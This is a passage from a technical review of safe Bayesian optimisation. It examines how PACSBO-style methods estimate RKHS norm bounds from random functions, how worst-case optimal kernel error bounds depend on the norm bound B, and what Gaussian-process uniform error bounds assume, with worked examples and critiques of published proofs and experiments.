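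(N − t)·(a²/3)·(average of P(x)² over the domain).

The experiments in the 2025 paper used N = 500 and a = 1 on a domain of width 1. With these settings, the average squared norm before any measurements is 500/3, or a norm of about 13, and the 79th largest of 1,000 norms is roughly 17. According to the paper, its generator allows norms of up to 500, but a norm of 500 would require all 500 bumps to have the same centre and the largest possible coefficient. The generator almost never produces a norm above 40.

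The earlier example of the unseen dip shows how N and a affect safety. With the exponential kernel, samples 0.2 apart and ‖s‖ = 1, a dip of depth 1 midway between two samples required a norm of about 3.3. With N = 500 and a = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, the remainder adds about 11 to the squared norm on average. A typical random function therefore has a norm of about 3.5, so B is likely to be large enough for the dip.

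With samples 0.02 apart, the remainder adds only about 1, so a typical norm is 1.4. A hidden dip of depth 1 now requires a norm of about 10. The resulting B implies that the interpolant is off by little more than 0.1 at the midpoint, which rules out the dip. To allow for it, the user would have to set a to about 10. The user cannot tell from the measurements whether 1 or 10 is right.

In the PACSBO paper, Tokmak and colleagues tested a setting that was too small, with a = 0.04 and N = 100 for a function of norm 2. Random functions generated with these values typically have a norm of about 0.2 before any measurements. PACSBO still made no unsafe queries, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did. The paper explains that an accurate network can still return a reasonable estimate in this case, but that the probabilistic guarantee loses its value.

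### The assumption that replaces the norm bound

The guarantee requires that, given the measurements, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions be independent draws from the same distribution. In practice, according to an appendix to the 2025 paper, the unknown function must be a sum of N bumps, with t of them fixed by the measurements and the rest drawn from the same distribution as in the generator.

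Taken literally, this description is hard to satisfy because it places bumps of f at the measured inputs, which the algorithm chooses only after f is fixed. The theorem requires only that the norms have matching distributions, but the paper gives no reason why they should match for a real system.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that users never have access to the distribution from which nature draws functions, so the assumption "implies a sampling oracle". They also say that generating random functions imposes a prior on f, so they "essentially are in the Bayesian setting". A Gaussian-process prior is an explicit assumption of the same kind.

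They defend their method by arguing that SafeOpt's guess for B also restricts which functions can occur. Their method at least covers functions with larger norms and adjusts B as measurements arrive. They add that researchers often mix frequentist and Bayesian methods.

Both approaches exclude functions before the first measurement, as the defence says, but their guarantees differ. With a correct B, SafeOpt's limit on failures applies to every function of norm at most B, including the user's. With random functions, γ = 0.1 is a share of functions, not of runs on one system. If a robot's function has a norm of 40, for example, the first B may be too small in nearly every run, and repeating the experiment with new random functions won't correct that.

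The user must also still choose the scale a. Doubling a doubles the norm of every remainder, much like doubling B in SafeOpt. But an overly cautious choice does less harm than in SafeOpt, because the B estimated from random functions usually falls as samples fill the domain. SafeOpt keeps its initial B however much data it collects.

### Local norms

Both algorithms also use separate norm bounds for parts of the domain. Restricting a function to a smaller domain never increases its norm and can greatly reduce it. In a poster on the 2025 method, Tokmak and colleagues show a function that is steep in the middle and nearly flat on both sides. Its norms on the left, middle and right parts are 0.15, 10.13 and 0.16. An algorithm that uses the largest norm everywhere explores the flat parts far more slowly than necessary.

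PACSBO uses three nested regions: the smallest convex region containing all the samples, that region enlarged by 10%, and the whole domain. These regions help little if the first safe inputs lie at opposite ends of the domain. The 2025 algorithm instead uses several cubes of increasing size around every sample, along with the whole domain. In each region, it estimates a norm bound, calculates a safe set and proposes a query. It then chooses the proposed query with the greatest uncertainty.

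Cubes also allow a finer list of candidate inputs. With six parameters and eight candidate values for each, the list has 262,144 entries. If the list covers the whole domain, neighbouring values are 0.14 apart, which can be too far for the algorithm to certify even the nearest candidate. If it covers only a cube of edge length 0.05, they are 0.007 apart.

Part of the reduction in B comes from the generator rather than from f. The 2025 experiments use 500 random bumps per unit of width, so a cube of width 0.1 gets 50, or slightly more if it contains many samples. Using fewer bumps is enough to reduce the typical random norm from 13 to about 4 before any measurements. The assumption about matching distributions must also hold separately in every cube.

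Cubes near the edge of the safe region are the most doubtful. Tokmak and colleagues argue that large norms occur mainly in unsafe regions, where the algorithm doesn't need to estimate them. Their example is a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if the constant is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if it is 1.0001.

However, a cube around a safe sample can extend into the unsafe region, and the algorithm then needs a bound for the whole cube. As with extrapolation, measurements from the safe part may not reveal a steep drop outside it.

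### Experiments

Tokmak and colleagues tested the norm estimate, B, on 200 functions that they built from 100 to 1,000 random bumps each and scaled to norms between 1 and 10. They sampled each function at random inputs and recalculated B after every new sample. B fell below the true norm for only 2 of the 200 functions, and it became tighter with more samples.

This result is weak evidence for real systems because the test functions, like the generator's, are sums of randomly placed bumps from the same kernel. The test functions also have smaller norms. None exceeds 10, while the norms of the generator's functions typically start at about 13. If the true norms had followed the generator's distribution, B should have been too small for about 16 of the 200 functions after a single calculation, unless the neural network's estimate had raised it. The network was also trained on functions of this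 kind, with norms from 0.5 to 30. The samples also came from the whole domain, including parts that a safe algorithm would avoid.

A second experiment compared the full algorithm with SafeOpt on one function of norm 5. The full algorithm found the maximum without making an unsafe query. SafeOpt did not reach the maximum in the available steps with B = 25, and it made unsafe queries with B = 1. The comparison did not include SafeOpt with the correct norm.

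The third set of experiments used six simulated control tasks. A standard reinforcement learning method first trained a controller for each task. The researchers then changed the simulator to imitate the move from simulation to a real machine and let the algorithms tune a constant correction to the controller's outputs.

| Task | Parameters tuned | Change after training | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
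| Cart pole | 1 | Longer pole | Pole falls |
| Mountain car | 1 | Weaker engine | Car doesn't finish at the goal |
| Swimmer | 2 | Two longer body links | Backward movement |
| Lunar lander | 2 | Wind of 3 m/s | Lander tips over or crashes |
| Half cheetah | 6 | Thicker back link | Fall |
| Ant | 8 | Thicker leg joint | Fall |

Over about 50 iterations, the new algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without an unsafe query. SafeOpt often violated the threshold with a small B, and with a large B it mostly explored very little or stopped early. In the half cheetah and ant tasks, even SafeOpt with a small B hardly explored, because its candidate inputs were too far apart. The new algorithm's advantage in those two tasks therefore comes at least partly from the cubes rather than the norm estimate. In a separate test with the function of norm 5, the algorithm explored less well without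 the cubes.

Finally, they tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real Furuta pendulum, which is attached to a rotating horizontal arm. The algorithm greatly improved the controller in 30 iterations, and every experiment was safe. PACSBO had earlier tuned a controller for the same kind of pendulum without a failure in 15 samples.

Nobody knows the true norms for the six tasks or the pendulum, so these results can't show that B was large enough. The SafeOpt experiments with B = 2.5 showed that an algorithm can avoid unsafe queries in most runs even if its norm bound is four times too small.

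### From one iteration to all of them

The scenario theorem covers a single iteration, but safety requires B to be large enough at every iteration. The 2025 paper claims that this holds with the same γ and κ. Its argument depends on how the algorithm combines each new bound with the previous one, but the paper is inconsistent here, since the printed algorithm keeps the larger of the two and the proofs in the appendix use the smaller.

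The intended rule must be to keep the smaller bound. The algorithm starts with B = ∞, so if it always kept the larger bound, B would stay infinite. The bounds in the experiments also fall as samples accumulate, which the printed rule doesn't allow.

The proof fails with the smaller bound. It defines τ as the first iteration at which B is too small, then limits the probability of ever reaching such an iteration by the theorem's probability for a fixed iteration. But τ depends on the outcomes, and B is too small at iteration τ by definition. Similarly, *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst can't keep recalculating ordinary confidence intervals and draw conclusions at a time that depends on the data. For a related type of bound, *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) notes that a version valid at each fixed time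 can't be extended to all times at once.

According to the proof, a previous bound that was reliable also remains reliable when the algorithm keeps it. But the algorithm keeps the previous bound only when it is smaller than the new one, so it selects the bound that is most likely to be too small.

A simple case shows that the claim itself is false. Suppose the measurements carry no information about the norm, so the random norms have the same distribution at every iteration, and the algorithm generates a new batch each time. With the settings above, each batch has a 1% chance of producing a B that more than 10% of the functions' norms exceed. The algorithm never raises its bound after such a batch. The chance of at least one such batch within 50 iterations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, rather than the claimed 1%.

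The rule can even keep a bound that the measurements have disproved. If a noise-free measurement raises ‖s‖ above the previous B, every new random function has a norm above that B, but the algorithm still keeps it.

There are two ways to repair the guarantee, assuming that the distributions match. The first is to keep the larger bound, as printed, but start from B = 0. B can then never fall below the first computed bound, so if that bound is large enough, all later ones are too, and the theorem for a single iteration is sufficient. However, B can no longer become tighter with more data, so the method loses its main advantage over a fixed guess.

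The second way is to fix the number of iterations in advance and divide both γ and κ among them. For 50 iterations, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01 become 0.002 and 0.0002 per iteration. All 50 bounds then hold simultaneously with the promised probability and confidence, so the algorithm may use the smallest. This takes at least 4,255 random functions per iteration, with none discarded. Generating them is feasible, but each B is the largest of 4,255 norms instead of the 79th largest of 1,000. Using cubes makes the bounds even larger, because the algorithm must also divide γ and κ among all the cubes it uses.

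In December 2025, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann applied the scenario approach to measurement noise in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. That paper does divide κ among the iterations, giving iteration t a share of 6κ/(π²t²), so the shares sum to κ over infinitely many iterations. The paper doesn't divide its counterpart of γ, so its argument limits the probability of failure at each iteration but not over a whole run. It also again assumes a known norm. All its experiments set the norm to 1, including one that tunes a simulated robot arm, and the paper doesn't explain how it obtained this value for the arm.

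## Do worst-case optimal error bounds reduce the dependence on the norm?

Worst-case optimal error bounds reduce the harm done by an overly large norm bound B where measurements are dense, but the user still has to supply B. Given B and a bound on the noise, these methods calculate the largest and smallest values that the unknown function could take at a test point. Far from the measurements, the gap between these values still grows at least in proportion to B.

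### The optimisation problem

Suppose that someone has measured f at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with results y₁, …, yₙ. Scharnhorst and colleagues define the upper end of the interval at x as the largest value of f(x) over all functions f in the RKHS that satisfy two constraints:

- ‖f‖ ≤ B
- |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ δ̄ for every measurement i

The norm constraint limits how much f can vary between the measured inputs. The noise constraint keeps f within δ̄ of every measurement, where δ̄ is the largest possible measurement error. It needs no assumption about the errors' distribution or independence, so it allows for a sensor that always reads slightly too high. The lower end of the interval is the smallest value f(x) can take under the same constraints.

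A computer can't search through all functions in an RKHS, but it doesn't need to. Any part of f that is orthogonal to the bumps at x₁, …, xₙ and x adds to the norm without changing the function's value at any of these inputs. The search can therefore ignore it, and the only unknowns left are the true values c₁, …, cₙ at the measured inputs. For a given choice of these values, the noise-free error bound yields the largest possible f(x). The upper end is therefore the maximum of

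s_c(x) + P(x)·√(B² − ‖s_c‖²)

over all c with |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ δ̄ and ‖s_c‖ ≤ B, where s_c is the minimum-norm interpolant of the values c and P is the power function. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find its global maximum.

Every value inside the interval belongs to some function that satisfies both constraints, so no one can narrow the interval without assuming more about f or the noise. Scharnhorst and colleagues also prove that an additional measurement never widens it. Repeated measurements at one input can determine the value there exactly. This happens if one result is too high by δ̄ and another too low by δ̄, because only the value midway between them fits both.

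### A case with two measurements

For example, let the kernel be squared exponential with length scale 1, and let the true norm be 2. Two measurements, at inputs 0 and 1, both give 1, and no error exceeds 0.1. The optimal intervals are:

| Test point | B = 2 (true norm) | B = 4 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 to 1.48 | 0.31 to 1.87 | −0.75 to 2.94 |
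| 3 | −1.62 to 1.79 | −3.74 to 3.91 | −9.74 to 9.93 |

At the measured input, only the noise limit matters. At the input 0.5, the interval is 4.6 times as wide for B = 10 as for B = 2. With a safety threshold of 0, this input counts as safe when B is the true norm or twice it, but not when B is five times the true norm.

At x = 3, raising B from 2 to 10 makes the interval 5.8 times as wide. The increase is more than fivefold because fitting the two measurements requires a squared norm of about 1, which leaves 3 of B² = 4 in the first case and 99 of B² = 100 in the second. As x moves further from the measurements, the half-width approaches √(B² − m²), where m is the smallest norm of any function that fits the data within the noise limit. This is close to B when B is much larger than m.

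Denser measurements reduce the effect of B. If the two inputs were 0.2 apart, P at their midpoint would be about 0.007, and even B = 10 would add only about 0.07 on each side. But safe exploration depends on the error bounds at the edge of the measured region, where P is larger.

The programme has no solution if B is below m, which is about 1.004 here. If the noise limit is right, the lack of a solution proves that B is too small. With B = 1.2, the programme has a solution and gives the interval 0.87 to 1.20 at the midpoint. But a function of norm 2 that fits both measurements could have any value there from 0.69 to 1.48, so the interval may exclude the true value without any warning.

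### What closed-form bounds give up

Before the convex programme, Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones derived a bound that is mostly a formula, in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*. For an estimate s, such as a GP's posterior mean, it can be written as

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² − m²) + δ̄·Σᵢ |wᵢ(x)| + |s̃(x) − s(x)|.

Here s̃ is the interpolant of the noisy measurements, and the weights w(x) = K⁻¹v(x) determine how strongly each measurement affects its value at x. The three terms bound the interpolation error, the effect of noise on the interpolant, and the distance between the interpolant and the estimate. Only m requires an optimisation, which the user solves once for the whole data set, whereas the convex programme must be solved twice for every test point.

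The formula gives a wider band than necessary because it adds two worst cases that generally require different measurement errors. One is the case that leaves the most norm for interpolation, and the other is the case that shifts the interpolant furthest at x. In the example with B = 2, the formula gives 0.69 to 1.51 at the midpoint if s = s̃, compared with the optimal 0.69 to 1.48. With more data, the excess width can be much larger. The sum of the weights can also grow when measurements lie close together, so additional data can widen the formula's band. Maddalena and colleagues saw this widening at the edges of the domain when they went from 20 samples to 100.

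The difference can affect whether a system counts as safe. In the chemical reactor simulation, Scharnhorst and colleagues used both bounds to predict regions that should contain the two concentrations. Their average area was 0.178 with the closed-form bound and 0.074 with the optimal bound. For one planned sequence of control actions, the closed-form interval extended below the minimum permitted concentration and the optimal interval did not, so only the optimal bound could certify the sequence as safe.

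### Limiting the total noise

*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* replaces the separate limits on each error with one limit on their total energy. In the simplest case, the constraints are

‖f‖² ≤ B² and Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² ≤ E.

The solution then looks like an ordinary GP confidence band. If f satisfies both constraints, then for any λ > 0 it also satisfies the combined constraint

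‖f‖² + (1/λ)·Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² ≤ B² + E/λ.

The largest f(x) under this single constraint has a closed form, μ(x) + β·σ(x), with

β² = B² + E/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Here μ and σ are the GP's posterior mean and standard deviation with noise setting λ. Every λ gives a valid upper limit, and the paper proves that the smallest of these limits equals the worst case. Finding the worst case therefore requires a search over one number instead of many unknown values, and stopping the search early gives a valid but wider interval. The best λ differs between test points, so no single GP band is optimal everywhere.

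In the two-point example, errors of up to 0.1 imply an energy limit of E = 0.02. For B = 2, setting λ = 0.01, the square of the error limit, gives an upper end of 1.51 at the midpoint. The best value, λ ≈ 0.023, gives 1.48, which matches the result with separate error limits because the worst errors at the midpoint are equal. At the measured input 0, the energy limit gives a wider interval, 0.86 to 1.14 instead of 0.90 to 1.10, because it allows one measurement to account for all the noise. With 100 measurements, it would allow a single error of 1.0, ten times the actual limit. If a limit is known for each error, it is therefore better to use those limits directly.

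The paper also identifies when the measurements do not tighten the bound. Among functions of norm B, the one with the largest value at x is a bump centred at x. If this bump fits all the results within the noise limit, the upper end is exactly B·√k(x, x), the same as with no data. This happens far from the data if the measured values are small enough for noise alone to explain them.

Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, extend the approach to functions with several outputs and to any combination of quadratic noise limits. The method uses a separate λ for each noise limit, so it covers both individual error limits and a single energy limit. Their analysis also shows why some earlier bounds are loose. For example, Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020) used a bound that amounts to setting every λ to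 δ̄². The noise then adds the number of measurements to β², so with B = 2 and 100 measurements, it adds 100 to a squared norm bound of 4.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, estimating its horizontal and vertical acceleration from measurements disturbed by wind. They scored each interval's width on a scale where 0 is the optimal width and 1 is the width without any data. With 100 measurements of both accelerations, the closed-form bound from *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* averaged 0.70 and reached 2.09 in the worst case, so its intervals were sometimes much wider than those computed without data. The method of Scharnhorst and colleagues averaged 0.22. It was optimal for a uniform error limit, but it could not take into account that the wind was stronger horizontally than vertically.

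With 1,000 measurements, a general convex solver took about 303 seconds on average to find the optimum. The new method took about 5 seconds with 100 optimisation steps and averaged 0.15. These improvements did not concern B, which equalled the true norm throughout.

### Dependence on B in a larger example

Scharnhorst and colleagues measured the effect of B directly. They took 100 samples of a two-input function, with errors of at most 1, and used a squared exponential kernel. They then increased B from 1,200 to 1,800 and 2,400. The table shows the average interval width.

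| Samples | Method | B = 1,200 | B = 1,800 | B = 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Optimal | 6.21 | 7.45 | 8.50 |
| Grid | Closed-form | 11.07 | 11.70 | 12.36 |
| Grid | GP band | 604.51 | 904.61 | 1,204.71 |
| Random | Optimal | 14.62 | 18.05 | 20.85 |
| Random | Closed-form | 64.78 | 65.91 | 67.07 |
| Random | GP band | 643.20 | 962.51 | 1,281.82 |

Doubling B widened the optimal intervals by 37% on the grid and 43% with random samples, which leave larger gaps. The closed-form intervals changed even less, but only because their noise terms were already large. Doubling the noise limit instead of B widened the optimal intervals on the grid by 67%. With dense data, a cautious B therefore widens the optimal intervals only moderately. But neighbouring grid points were less than half a length scale apart and the grid covered the whole domain, so the experiment provides little evidence about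 extrapolation.

The GP band's width nearly doubles when B doubles, because its multiplier contains B. At B = 1,200, the band is already about five times as wide as the function's range. Much of this gap arises because the kernel has k(x, x) = 1 although the function's values span more than 100, which keeps σ(x) large relative to B even near the data. A kernel with a larger amplitude would reduce the norm and give a much narrower band.

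*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* points out that GP bands of this kind also tend to overstate the effect of noise in unexplored regions. These bands multiply the noise term by σ(x), which is largest where there are no measurements.

With enough data, probabilistic bands can become narrower than worst-case intervals. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* compares the two on random functions of norm 1, using up to 1,000 samples and independent noise. The worst-case intervals were much narrower when data were scarce but barely improved after a certain number of samples. The probabilistic bands kept shrinking because independent errors average out. But if a sensor always reads 0.05 too high, these bands shrink around the wrong value. A worst-case interval remains valid if its noise limit covers the offset and B is correct.

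### How these papers choose B

Scharnhorst and colleagues obtained B = 1,200 with their safety-factor method. Maddalena and colleagues used the same approach for a two-input test function and obtained 196.1, but they used noise-free values, which a user with only noisy measurements would not have.

Both test functions, a polynomial and a polynomial plus a sine, also lie outside the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel, so no safety factor could make B valid. A function in this RKHS on a square must extend analytically to the whole plane with a finite norm, which requires the extension to be square-integrable. The only analytic extension of each test function is its own formula, which is not square-integrable over the plane.

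The intervals can still contain such a function f if another function g, with norm at most B, stays close to it. If g is within ε of f everywhere, a user can raise the noise limit from δ̄ to δ̄ + ε, calculate the intervals for g, and widen them by ε on each side. The widened intervals are guaranteed to contain f, but the user has to know both ε and a norm bound for g.

The two papers on optimal bounds by Lahr and colleagues avoid having to estimate B in their experiments by generating random functions, scaling them to norm 1 and setting B = 1. This is a fair way to compare bounds, but it doesn't test what happens when B is wrong. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* lists the need to know B as a limitation of the method. It notes that users typically estimate B from data, citing PACSBO as an example, and leaves the effect of a wrong value to future research.

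## Does modelling the function as a Gaussian process sample avoid the norm?

Modelling the unknown function f as a sample from a Gaussian process (GP) removes the norm bound B from the error bound. The user must instead assume that f is a random draw from the chosen prior, with the right kernel and length scale. If the length scale is too long, the error band becomes too narrow, much as it does when B is too small.

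### The error bound

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that f is a draw from a GP with mean zero and a known kernel. They also assume that the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a known variance λ. Given the data, f(x) is then normally distributed with the posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) from the first section. Their proof extends this result from single inputs to the whole domain.

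1. Lay a virtual grid over the domain, so that every input lies within a distance τ of a grid point. Nobody takes measurements on this grid. Let M be the number of grid points.
2. A normally distributed quantity lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2). Setting c² = β(τ) = 2 ln(M/δ) makes this probability δ/M at each grid point. By the union bound, which adds up the probabilities, the chance that f leaves the band at any grid point is at most δ.
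3. Between an input and its nearest grid point, f changes by at most L_f·τ, where L_f is its Lipschitz constant. The posterior mean changes by at most L_μ·τ and the standard deviation by at most ω(τ), and the user can calculate both limits from the kernel and the data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every input x in the domain therefore satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β(τ)·σ(x) + γ(τ),

γ(τ) = (L_f + L_μ)·τ + √β(τ)·ω(τ).

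On the unit interval, M is at most 1 + 1/τ. With δ = 0.01, the multiplier √β is about 4.8 at τ = 0.001 and 6.1 at τ = 0.000001, so making the grid a thousand times finer widens the main term by only about a quarter. The number of input dimensions matters more, because β grows roughly in proportion to it. On the six-dimensional unit cube with τ = 0.000001, the multiplier is about 13.

SafeOpt's confidence intervals need only part of this proof because SafeOpt works on a finite list of candidates. The list can serve as the grid, and γ disappears. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is again 4.8, regardless of the function's norm.

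The GP assumption also makes it easier to handle inputs that an algorithm chooses using earlier results. The posterior accounts for those results, so the band at each step remains valid. To cover all steps at once, the user can assign 6δ/(π²t²) of the total failure probability δ to step t. At step 50, this raises the multiplier from 4.8 to 6.3.

The largest part of γ usually comes from ω(τ). Lederer and colleagues derive an upper bound on ω(τ) that shrinks only as √τ and grows with the number of measurements. For example, with a squared exponential kernel of height 1 and length scale 0.2, ten measurements, and λ = 0.01, the term √β·ω adds about 0.5 to the band at τ = 10⁻⁶, which is a lot for a function whose typical size is 1. Reducing τ to 10⁻⁸, the value they use in their simulations, lowers the term to 0.05.

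A simpler argument gives a much smaller limit. The difference between σ(x) and σ(x′) is at most the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′). That standard deviation equals the kernel distance dₖ(x, x′) before any measurement, and measurements can only reduce it. For the squared exponential kernel, this distance is at most τ/ℓ, so at τ = 0.000001 the term adds about 0.00003.

### A Lipschitz constant from the prior

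A user who doesn't know L_f can use the prior to derive a bound on it that holds with a stated probability. If the kernel is smooth enough, the slope of a GP draw is a draw from another GP, whose kernel is the mixed second derivative ∂²k/∂x∂x′. Bounding the slope of f then means bounding the maximum of this second GP. Lederer and colleagues first bound the expected maximum, using the number of small balls needed to cover the domain. They then apply the Borell–TIS inequality, which bounds the probability that the maximum exceeds its expected value by a given amount.

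For one input on an interval of length r, the result is

L_f = s·√(2 ln(2/δ_L)) + 12√6·max(s, √(r·L′)),

where s is the largest standard deviation of the slope, L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel, and δ_L is the accepted probability of failure. For a squared exponential kernel with height 1 and length scale ℓ, s = 1/ℓ and L′ ≈ 1.38/ℓ³. With ℓ = 0.2 on the unit interval, s is 5 and L′ is about 173. With δ_L = 0.01, the two terms are about 16 and 386, so L_f is about 400.

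Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a GP crosses a level, shows that at least 99% of draws from this prior have slopes below about 17 throughout the interval, so the theorem's value is more than 20 times too large. In the test by Lederer and colleagues, it was 10 to 100 times too large. Their 2021 extension, *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derives a tighter limit, about 175 in this example.

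A Lipschitz constant this loose does little harm because the error bound contains L_f only in the product L_f·τ. At τ = 0.001, a Lipschitz constant of 400 adds 0.4 to the band. Refining the grid to τ = 0.000001 reduces that to 0.0004 and raises √β only from 4.8 to 6.1. The probability of failure is now at most δ + δ_L, or 2%, because both theorems have to hold.

The Lipschitz constant therefore matters very little in this bound, unlike in methods that use it without any prior. It only limits how much the function can change over a distance τ, so knowing its exact value wouldn't protect against a wrong kernel. It also has to be finite, which excludes the exponential kernel, whose samples are too rough to have a Lipschitz constant.

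### The robot-arm simulation

Lederer and colleagues used the bound to control systems whose dynamics contain an unknown function f. Their controller subtracts the estimate μ to cancel f, then adds a correction −k_c·r, where r is a weighted sum of the tracking errors in position and velocity and k_c sets the correction's strength. As a result, r changes at the rate f − μ − k_c·r, and its size shrinks whenever it exceeds |f − μ|/k_c. A limit on |f − μ| therefore gives a region in which the tracking error must eventually settle.

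They simulated a two-joint arm moving in a plane. Its state consists of two angles and two velocities, each between −π and π. The GP learned from 81 points with all four values between −1 and 1, a region that is about 1% of the domain's volume. They assumed L_f was known. The arm followed its planned path closely, and the bound gave a region that the arm would not leave after an initial phase. The 2021 paper repeats the simulation with more widely spread training points and a stronger correction.

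These simulations show that users can calculate the bound and apply it to a control problem. They are weaker evidence that the prior is right. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01, the multiplier for four inputs is about 13, and a band of 13 standard deviations can contain the function even if the kernel describes it poorly. The arm's dynamics also follow from mechanics and were not sampled from a GP.

### Why draws have infinite norm

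Mercer's series shows why a GP draw usually has infinite RKHS norm. Its coefficients are wⱼ = √λⱼ·zⱼ, where the zⱼ are independent and standard normal. The squared norm Σⱼ wⱼ²/λⱼ therefore equals Σⱼ zⱼ², and each term adds 1 on average. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* states that if the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for squared exponential and Matérn kernels, a draw lies outside it with probability one. Driscoll's theorem describes which larger RKHSs contain the draws, and *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) extends it to a wider class of spaces.

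The same effect appears with finitely many samples. Under the GP assumption, the interpolant of n exact samples has expected squared norm tr(K·K⁻¹) = n. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) uses this trace to show that draws lie outside their own RKHS. With 1,000 exact samples, the squared norm would be about 1,000, while a norm bound of B = 10 allows at most 100.

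Neither the Gaussian process (GP) assumption nor the norm bound implies the other. Functions with a finite RKHS norm have probability zero under the GP prior, so almost every draw violates every norm bound. For the same reason, the GP guarantee could fail for every function with a finite norm without contradicting the theorem.

In the 2021 paper, Lederer and colleagues call the GP assumption weaker because the space of possible draws is much larger than the RKHS. With a squared exponential kernel of any length scale, the prior gives some probability to functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. But the guarantee covers only a share of the possible draws, which is at least 1 − δ when weighted by the prior, and the length scale determines those weights. A plant's function that is much rougher than typical draws may fall outside that share.

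### One plant or an average over many

A safety case is an engineer's argument that one particular plant is safe, but the GP guarantee, like the guarantee for random functions, only averages over the functions that the prior could produce. If the measurements are exact and the inputs are fixed, nothing about a single plant is random, so the band either contains its function or doesn't.

In this noise-free case, the GP band protects a single plant in the same way as a norm bound. By the error bound from the first section, the band s(x) ± 4.8·P(x) contains every function in the RKHS with

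‖f‖² ≤ ‖s‖² + 23,

since 4.8² is about 23. Some functions with a larger norm leave the band. An engineer whose plant has a finite norm has therefore, in effect, chosen B = √(‖s‖² + 23), even though B appears nowhere in the formula.

Statisticians have studied how often Bayesian bands contain one fixed function. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (2017) describes earlier results for a related model with a fixed nominal level. In that model, as data accumulate, the actual coverage can fall far below the nominal level or approach 100%, depending on whether the prior's smoothness matches the function's. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) examines the squared exponential kernel and describes it as "rather unclear" whether Bayesian methods provide reliable uncertainty statements. The review *Gaussian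 processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* notes that the probabilistic nature of GPs is difficult to rely on when a system must satisfy its constraints at all times. It describes assuming a bounded RKHS norm as the alternative.

In defence of the GP approach, engineers can express some of what they know about a plant as a prior. A manufacturer with records from a hundred similar arms could estimate the prior from those records, and δ would then approximate the share of arms for which the band fails. Lederer and colleagues note that engineers also often know roughly how large and how steep a function can get.

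Measurements can also test a prior. If the prior and the noise variance are right, yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y follows a chi-squared distribution with mean n and standard deviation √(2n). For 50 measurements, the value should be 50, give or take 10, so a value of 100 would be strong evidence against the prior. But this test covers only the region the user has sampled.

The 2021 paper gives an example of this problem. The function (1 − tanh(100x₂))·x₁ is almost zero for positive x₂ and close to 2x₁ for negative x₂, with a sharp change near x₂ = 0. All 20 training samples had positive x₂. Ordinary fitting therefore does not account for the larger values elsewhere, and the error bound often fails where x₂ is negative.

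To prevent this, Lederer and colleagues add constraints when they fit the kernel. The user states how large and how steep f might be, and the constraints restrict the fit to kernels whose probabilistic limits on height and slope are at least that large. In 1,000 runs with the cliff function, they greatly reduced the violations. The constraints also helped in another test where the researchers chose kernel parameters at random, without any data.

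In the cliff example, the user had to supply a maximum height of 8 and a maximum slope of 400 across the cliff. Both match the true function exactly, and the user could not have learned either from the samples in the flat half. The constraints are also weak because the limits on draws are loose. For the kernel with ℓ = 0.2, the slope limit is 175, although at least 99% of draws have slopes below 17. This kernel would pass the check for an engineer who expects slopes of 150, even though it almost never produces them.

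### When the length scale is wrong

Most users fit the length scale and height of the kernel to the same measurements by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP assigns to the data. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes this as typical. Users then calculate error bounds as if they had known the fitted values from the start.

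A band computed with the wrong length scale can be far too narrow. Suppose f is a draw from a GP with a squared exponential kernel of height 1 and length scale 0.2, and the user has exact samples at two inputs 0.2 apart. Midway between them, the correct standard deviation is 0.17, so a multiplier of 4.8 gives a half-width of 0.84. If the user assumes a length scale of 1, the standard deviation becomes 0.007 and the half-width 0.034. This band misses the true value at the midpoint for about 86% of draws, although the user has accepted a failure probability of 1%.

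Fitting the height has a different effect. With exact data and a fixed length scale, the best-fitting squared height is ‖s‖²/n, where ‖s‖ is the interpolant's norm for a kernel of height 1. Repeating the earlier comparison with this fitted height gives an implied norm bound of

B = ‖s‖·√(1 + 23/n).

This is 1.21 times the interpolant's norm for 50 samples and 1.02 times for 500. For a function with a finite norm, the GP band thus works like the safety factor of Scharnhorst and colleagues, except that the factor falls towards 1 as data accumulate, even if all the new samples come from a flat part of the domain.

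### Bounds for unknown hyperparameters

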